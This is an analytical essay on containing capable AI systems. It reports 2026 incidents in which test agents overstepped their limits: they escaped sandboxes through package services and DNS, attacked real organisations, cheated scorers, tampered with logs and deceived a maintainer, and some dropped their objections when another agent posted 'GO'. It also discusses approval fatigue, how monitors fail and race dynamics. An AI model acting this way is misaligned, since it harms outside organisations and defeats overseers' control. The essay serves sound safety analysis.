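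Most of the AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing which partners had told them false things.

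The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that used to raise money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

A gatekeeper who has to answer for her decision should be harder to persuade than these participants, who had no duty to resist, no written rule to follow and no warning that their partner might be dangerous. Shifting 13 points on a survey about public policy is also a much smaller step than deciding to break a safety rule. The donation task is closer to a gatekeeper's decision because people gave up real money, but they gave at most £1, to a respected charity.

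In other respects the gatekeeper is worse off, because she deals with the same system every week, on a subject it may understand better than she does. Knowing more about the subject may help her only a little: the AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the topic and 5.4 among those who knew relatively much. But the AI models in the study had been told to persuade. A membrane system might not be trying to, and its eloquence would then matter less, although a confident explanation of a bad design could still mislead her.

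Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A gatekeeper may also stop believing an argument after having time to think, but by then the file has been released. The firm could make her wait before confirming an approval. It is unknown whether a few days would be long enough, because the researchers measured nothing between the conversation and the follow-up.

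### Approval fatigue

A system doesn't have to persuade a gatekeeper who approves everything. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since perfect reviewers would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. To find out whether reviewers notice dangerous commands, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those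 that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were in a test environment, so they may have cared less about damage than they would on their own computers. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the result while announcing a replacement for manual approval. But even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

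Users also grant lasting exceptions by writing rules that let matching commands run without a permission request, so one careless rule can let through many commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such rules, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

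Experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have shifted their attention from individual steps to the overall direction of the work. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if users notice a problem before it does harm.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's sandbox, which blocks network access by default, cut permission requests by 84%. With that reduction, a person who had an hour to judge 100 requests would have only 16 to judge, and the time for each would rise from 36 seconds to nearly four minutes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the sandbox removes only harmless ones, the dangerous share also rises to one in 160, so each remaining request is more likely to deserve attention. The user also approves far fewer requests,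 which gives them less chance to form a habit of saying yes.

Users' treatment of plans fits this explanation. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to relate to what the user wants. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. The 84% is only a count of requests, so it doesn't show whether users judged the remaining ones any better.

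None of these figures comes from trained gatekeepers. Claude Code's users approve commands in the middle of their own work, and the testers believed they were there to write code. The membrane firm's gatekeeper makes one main decision a week, with laboratory results and a written rule in front of her, so she may do much better. Her attention is more likely to fade over a year of good files than over an afternoon of requests, and the experiment doesn't show how fast that happens. The firm can measure this by occasionally giving her a recipe with a known fault, as it would to test an AI reviewer, and stopping the file at the next stage if she approves it.

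### Protections for gatekeepers

The firm can start by limiting what the gatekeeper reads. The fixed form described earlier, with no free text, leaves the AI little room to plead. The closest test of this is an experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues shortened and slowed the AI's messages. That reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, a little under a third, and left it about as persuasive as the coached debaters were on average. A form without sentences should reduce persuasion further, but the experiment didn't try one.

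Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related test of an AI approver, a model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic also let it read the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the approver did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

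Even without the explanations, the approver missed 17% of these cases, or about nine of only 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the approver treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A human gatekeeper could easily make the same mistake. If she allowed the membrane system to query a database in March, she may assume in June that the permission still holds, although the database has since started accepting uploads.

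Withholding explanations has a drawback, because the gatekeeper may need to know why a polymer should resist chlorine. The firm could give the explanation to a chemist who has no power to widen the system's access, and reserve that power for a security officer who never reads anything the system writes. To get a network connection, the system would have to persuade the chemist, who would then have to persuade the officer. This is a real obstacle, although the officer may find a sincere colleague more convincing than any machine.

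Yudkowsky's games don't test a firm that divides the power to release the AI, since his rules give that power to a single gatekeeper and forbid consulting a committee. He suggested variants in which several gatekeepers must agree, or in which the gatekeeper has no right to release the AI, but left them for other people to try. His wins are therefore weak evidence that such a firm would fail.

One way to divide approval is to require two reviewers. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 25%. They would catch fewer if each relaxed because the other was checking. An approval from someone who isn't paying attention adds very little protection, whether it is the second of two or one of the five votes that Guillotine would require to loosen isolation.

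Anthropic's experiment suggests how much a different kind of second reviewer can add. Anthropic ran its automatic approver on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943. The approver therefore added far more to the testers' review than they added to its. But these were planted commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Human review might add more than the approver for an unfamiliar membrane, because the danger could depend on something that only an experienced chemist would recognise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

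The automatic approver also leaves fewer decisions to the user, because it returns control only after refusing three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then makes the final decision on the requests that the approver flagged as most dangerous. If she clicks "yes" out of habit, the earlier refusals achieve nothing. She should at least see why the approver refused.

Rotation might help with fatigue. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is a reason to keep shifts short, but Anthropic didn't test whether a fresh reviewer restores the higher rate. A new gatekeeper also has less reason to feel loyal to the system than one who has already received forty good membranes from it. But rotation gives the system more people to try to persuade. If each of ten gatekeepers has an independent 5% chance of giving in during her turn, and any of them can grant access alone, the chance that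 at least one gives in is about 40%. Rotation is therefore safer for people who can only read or refuse than for people who can grant access.

The firm can also build the system so that nobody operating it can grant an exception. Anthropic's original design for Cowork worked this way. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside had the authority to run a command beyond the barrier. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a tired user or a clever hidden instruction can get a command past the sandbox. The membrane firm could use an export device that physically can't send more than 1 megabyte a week. Even a gatekeeper who was exhausted, or convinced that the system needs 2 megabytes, couldn't raise the limit.

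Anthropic's evidence for this kind of design is its experience with the product, and the company later dropped the design to make Cowork more reliable. Someone can always rebuild a barrier that has no switch. For example, the membrane firm's managers could order a faster export device, and a gatekeeper who had seen what the system could do would probably be the one to argue for it.

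## How isolation failed in tests during 2026

The containment failures that came to light in 2026 involved AI agents being trained or tested on computers with some connection to a network. The agents used that connection in ways their operators hadn't expected. None of them talked a gatekeeper into letting it out. Most of the tests were in cybersecurity, where an agent has to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of text called a flag. Developers want to measure everything the model can do, so they usually run these tests without the filters that stop customers from using it for hacking. Isolation is then the main protection for people outside.

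None of the agents was behind an air gap. OpenAI's agents were connected to a service they needed for installing software, Anthropic's had internet access by mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service on its own network that could download packages from the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and reached the rest of the internet through it.

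The service also connected the sandboxes to one another. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, but in May they began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, at first to ask for a missing file and later to share credentials and methods. OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access around this time, but the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
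| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that it could continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the package service until it stopped working | Staff found that agents had administrator access, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice; Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
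| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research network | An alert led staff to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect the agents with the attack |

OpenAI made that connection indirectly, 55 days after its agents first reached the internet. The alert on 19 July was about activity inside OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two weeks earlier, staff had discovered the agents' administrator access only because heavy traffic had crashed the package service. Agents that generated less traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

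The rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet for less than two days, and for part of that time no cybersecurity tests were running. OpenAI had closed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found others. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but it then succeeded through Artifactory. Other agents had reached the internet the day before, so a stronger virtual machine alone would not have kept the agents off the internet.

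At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They copied four private code repositories, obtained some private data and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also used a customer's application on another cloud service, Modal, as a base for the attack. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

The agents were looking for answers to their test, ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's shorter account (2026), adds that most of the agents already had the correct flag, obtained by cheating. Some had read online that the scorer would also check how they had found it, and they passed this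 on. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and stayed out of it. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. An agent can therefore drop its objections when another agent tells it to continue, even if the other agent has no authority to approve the action.

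Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

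Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June and the takeover on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, but its source is OpenAI's own technical report. The admission is credible because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders still can't tell whether there were other warnings.

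OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. It also uses software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That may still not be enough when 1,200 agents share a message board. If 120 would otherwise have attacked, about one still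 would, and it could share what it found with the rest.

OpenAI announced another failure in late September. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), reports that OpenAI caught an agent using DNS to reach an outside chatbot. Programs use DNS to find internet servers by name, so operators can easily leave it open when they close everything else. As in July, the agent got out through a supporting service. Green also mentions a milder case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites.

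### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Another company, Irregular, had provided the test environments. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Unlike OpenAI's package service, this connection served no purpose in the test.

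Four of the runs used a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, attacked the real one instead, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public catalogue. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

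The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The unreleased model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign of progress in the newest model being the one that stopped, but warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish it.

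The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Spot checks would probably have missed the problem too. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 records would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic later ran a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. The company already knew of four incidents, all in environments from the same partner and with the same mistaken connection. The search found those four again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of whether Claude can recognise its own misconduct.

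Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of the problem. It said it would monitor test records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. It also thought clearer instructions about which systems Claude could attack would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But instructions work only if the model follows them. Testing the connection would have revealed the mistake before any model used it.

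### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access, because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what they could do with a human attacker's resources. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. That barrier held, so AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox.

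The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The runs weren't independent, so nine of 43 shouldn't be read as a rate of 21% for Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it left behind.

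In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and had depended on human vigilance to prevent it.

The agents did all this between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the institute had no monitoring designed for watching the test live, and it might have learned of the activity much later if the agent had used less conspicuous traffic.

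AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access. It is also introducing finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

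### Careless configuration or capable systems

These failures may have happened because operators configured their sandboxes carelessly, or because AI systems have become too capable for ordinary sandboxes. Anthropic favours the first explanation for its own cases, which it considers closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Claude used basic methods and went through an open connection, so checking the connection could have prevented these failures. The head of Coder also plays down the escape in the TechRadar piece, whose title calls it a "red herring". Coder sells environments for agents to work in, so it has a commercial interest in promoting better environments as the answer.

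OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' capability. It had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

Anthropic's explanation makes its models look less dangerous, and OpenAI's makes its security look less careless. Green points out that OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI confirmed in its own report that agents used a recent, publicly known flaw when they took over part of its network on 19 July. A routine update would have closed that path, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier.

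The UK AISI's runs also weaken Anthropic's account. Anthropic attributes much of what Claude did to the false statement that it had no internet access. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still tried to deceive real people. AISI can't say how far the agent believed those people were part of a test, so a mistaken belief may have contributed there too.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as careless. Anthropic's open connection was plainly a mistake, while OpenAI's package service was a deliberate compromise, because agents that can't install software can't do much of the work. OpenAI could have filled the service with approved packages in advance and given it no outside connection. Agents that took it over could then have used it to exchange messages but not to reach the internet. However, staff would have had to add every new package themselves.

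Whether it is careless to skip that work depends on what the agents can do. AISI says open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that AISI was too slow to reconsider it as models improved. This also seems the best explanation of OpenAI's failure. A live package service goes from a reasonable risk to a serious weakness once agents can discover new flaws in it. Better configuration could have prevented all three July cases, but operators have to choose a configuration before they know how capable the next model is.

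### Lessons for the membrane firm

None of these systems worked under the membrane firm's rule, which allows only one reviewed file to leave each week. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a true air gap would hold. They do show that an operator can close the obvious connection and overlook a service with its own connection. The firm's system might use a library that downloads papers on request, or simulation software that contacts its maker to check a licence, and either could become a second way out. The firm can avoid this by copying the papers in by hand and buying software that works offline.

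Shared storage could also defeat the firm's weekly reset. The firm starts each Monday with an empty disk, but the system could leave itself notes in a package cache or a list of scheduled simulations if nobody clears them. Clearing them may not be enough if the firm also trains the system on its earlier work. OpenAI erased the message board when it rebuilt its package service, but agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI notes that their model had trained while the earlier board was in use.

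A contained system may also learn more about its surroundings than the operators intend. In April, AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox with some countermeasures had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The membrane system could learn about its gatekeeper in the same way, perhaps from user names in a log.

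The firm should also be careful not to ask for the impossible. If no polymer can meet its targets for salt, flow and price, a system that has to produce a design every week has an incentive to find another way to pass the test. The firm can let it answer "no design found" and reward that answer more than a design produced by cheating. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, though the firm would still have to recognise when the system was giving up too early.

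Two of the attacks also bear on how the file should be reviewed. In AISI's case, a maintainer read the agent's proposed code and refused it. In Anthropic's case, a security company's automatic scanner installed Claude's package to examine it, which ran the hidden code and sent the company's credentials to Claude. This is another reason for the membrane firm to inspect its file only as data, on a computer that holds no passwords and has no network connection. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging for human review, but it is a single case, and the code came from strangers. The gatekeeper may be less suspicious, because her own firm chose and paid for the system that produced the file.

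## Why organisations loosen containment

An organisation can loosen containment and still consider safety important, as OpenAI and AISI may have when they gave their agents network connections. A freer system is usually more useful, and a rival may already have one. Isolation also slows down daily work, and people get used to a risk that hasn't yet hurt anybody. The membrane firm may face all these pressures by the tenth week, when its manager asks for a second file.

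### Tools and agents

If an AI system that only gave advice were as useful as one that acts, nobody would have much reason to let AI systems act. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) argued that people should, by default, picture advanced AI as a system that gives advice. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool, which advises, and an agent, which acts.

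Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool uses the data it has to work out which action would best achieve some aim, then describes that action. An agent does the same calculation and carries the action out. Karnofsky believed that programmers could usually leave out this last step, even in a very capable system. He distinguished a tool from an oracle trapped in a box, because a tool would not want to get out and would have no reason to trick its user.

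Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before other teams did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the non-profit's theories of safe AI, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply is a fair criticism of the non-profit, but it doesn't show that people will stick to tools. Even he expected tools to gain some freedom. A tool that needed more data would first propose how to collect it, and its operators could stop reviewing particular steps once they were confident in them.

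In 2016 the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would beat tools on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that if one step takes a fraction f of the total time, eliminating it makes the whole process only

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. Suppose the AI system takes two days to design each membrane, and people take five days to approve, make and test it. A system that designed membranes instantly would cut the week to five days, so the firm would work only 1.4 times as fast. As the AI improves, people account for more of the remaining delay, and the firm gains more by removing them.

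People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team, and at first grandmasters chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, by around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the humans on the other side, including mouse slips.

Gwern argues that an agent can become more intelligent by choosing what to try next, which lets it learn more from the same effort. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, but it rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This is plausible for task performance, but it doesn't account for harm from unwanted actions.

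An AI system can get much of this advantage inside a boundary. AlphaGo didn't need the internet to play against itself, and the membrane system can already choose its own simulations. But the membrane system can't run real experiments at its own pace. It learns from about fifty sheets a year, while a rival's system with an automated workshop might make fifty in a day. The pressure to open the boundary is therefore greatest where simulations are poor, and designs also need the most careful checking there.

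A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the resources the plan can use include the tool itself. The best plan for making a cheaper membrane might be to put the system in charge of the workshop. The gatekeeper would then read a recommendation to give the system more access, even if the system was not trying to escape.

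In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disagrees with Gwern. He argues that people want services, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and that a collection of systems with bounded tasks can provide them. Some of those systems would develop new services, so continued progress would not require a single agent with broad goals.

Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to hand decisions to AI systems where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks they have much less reason to hand over long-term strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The membrane firm could let software adjust the pump during a test while its managers decide which membrane to sell. He admits that there is no sharp line between services and agents, and that people will probably build general agents too unless someone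 actively prevents it.

So far, the market has mostly developed as Gwern expected. Anthropic says that coding agents are of limited use without access to the user's files, command line and network. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It campaign site, says that AI companies build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why experts seemed unconcerned about AI, but had since changed his view.

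Drexler's point about strategy has proved more accurate. Claude Code users approve almost every command but reject plans far more often, so they have given up more control over the steps than over the direction of the work.

### A race between two teams

An organisation that would accept a slower system may still worry about a rival that won't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

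A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The "enmity" between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting a few precautions.

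Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time. Its expected payoff rises to 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544, while the other team's falls to 0.32. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both teams are at 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is only 0.25.

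At this point neither team can gain by changing its own safety level alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. To find it for n teams, suppose they all choose s and one team makes a further small cut of ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth es. But it was already going to win one race in n, and in those races the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

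es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and 80% of races end in disaster.

These results change when each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams then cut safety more than stronger ones. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x (up to 2) chooses safety s = x/2. The more capable team still wins, but when µ = 1 its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages only one-third.

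If everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the second team's expected payoff from losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake, which leaves room for hardly any precautions when the race is close.

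The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity (e) and importance of skill (µ) | Neither team's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because they can't react to being behind or only just ahead. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to this position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. AI companies now publish test scores for their new models, so they know much more about each other.

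The model treats every precaution as a delay and leaves out binding agreements between teams. It also assumes that every team loses everything in a disaster, so each has some reason to be careful. A toxic membrane would harm people who drink the water, but it might not harm the rival firm. If the membrane firm doesn't have to pay for that harm, it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

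*The AGI Containment Problem*, a 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues, said that the containment measures proposed until then seemed too burdensome for competitive projects. They thought researchers were unlikely to adopt more than light containment for their work at the time, and warned that this would probably not be enough for systems that could improve themselves.

The connected sandboxes of 2026 fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence that rivalry loosens containment, because agents that can't install software are less useful even to a company with no competitors.

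### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic gave clearer evidence when it cited competition as a reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The original policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's analysis of the change, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

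Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. GovAI reports that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk from AI depends on all the leading developers, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

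Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model, in which a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

Critics and defenders disagreed about how firm the original promise had been. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fell behind.

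Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said the policy had always allowed revisions and included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

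Any company in a race can argue, as Anthropic does, that pausing alone would achieve little. Anthropic may be right, but in the two-team example both teams reason correctly and still end up worse off than if both had stayed safe. Companies also have a financial incentive to believe the argument, because they earn money by continuing. If a company's promise lapses when rivals don't match it, it gives the least protection when competition is strongest.

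Competition doesn't always win, however. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training or testing after the incidents of July 2026.

### Getting used to the risk

An organisation can also loosen its precautions without pressure from a rival, and without noticing. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had eroded one. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved more flights.

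When O-rings came back eroded from later shuttle flights, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a booster joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, the people involved largely followed their organisation's procedures. Each time they accepted a fault, they widened what they considered normal, so no single decision looked reckless.

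The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a broader kind of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, an organisation's work moves within three limits. Past the first the organisation goes bankrupt, past the second its staff have an unacceptable workload, and past the third it has accidents. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, and both tend to push the work towards the accident limit, though nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

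One of Rasmussen's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it, but nobody could see how the decisions would combine.

In both accounts, people treat the absence of an accident as evidence that they are safe. If the membrane firm connects its system to an online database and has no accident for a hundred weeks, it can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3% a week. At 3% a week, the chance of an accident within a year is still about four in five.

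In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access had since become routine, and Anthropic said its developers were more productive as a result.

Organisations may loosen containment out of habituation, but also as a sound response to better models and safeguards. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with the models' capabilities and access. It also argues that organisations give up more by refusing to deploy agents as the agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team.

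The reasoning is sensible, but it depends on numbers that the company doesn't give. Suppose the chance of a serious failure falls from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000, while the damage from each failure rises from £10,000 to £1 million. The expected loss per task then rises from £10 to £100, even though failures are rarer. If developers also give the agent ten times as many tasks, the total expected loss rises a hundredfold.

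In April 2026, Anthropic decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. It has also publicly reported that Claude models escaped a sandbox to complete a task and decrypted the answers to a test. But NASA's engineers also knew about the eroded O-rings, so knowing about a fault isn't enough to prevent habituation. One way to distinguish habituation from justified trust would be to check whether Anthropic had decided in advance what evidence would justify more access and what would make it withdraw that access.

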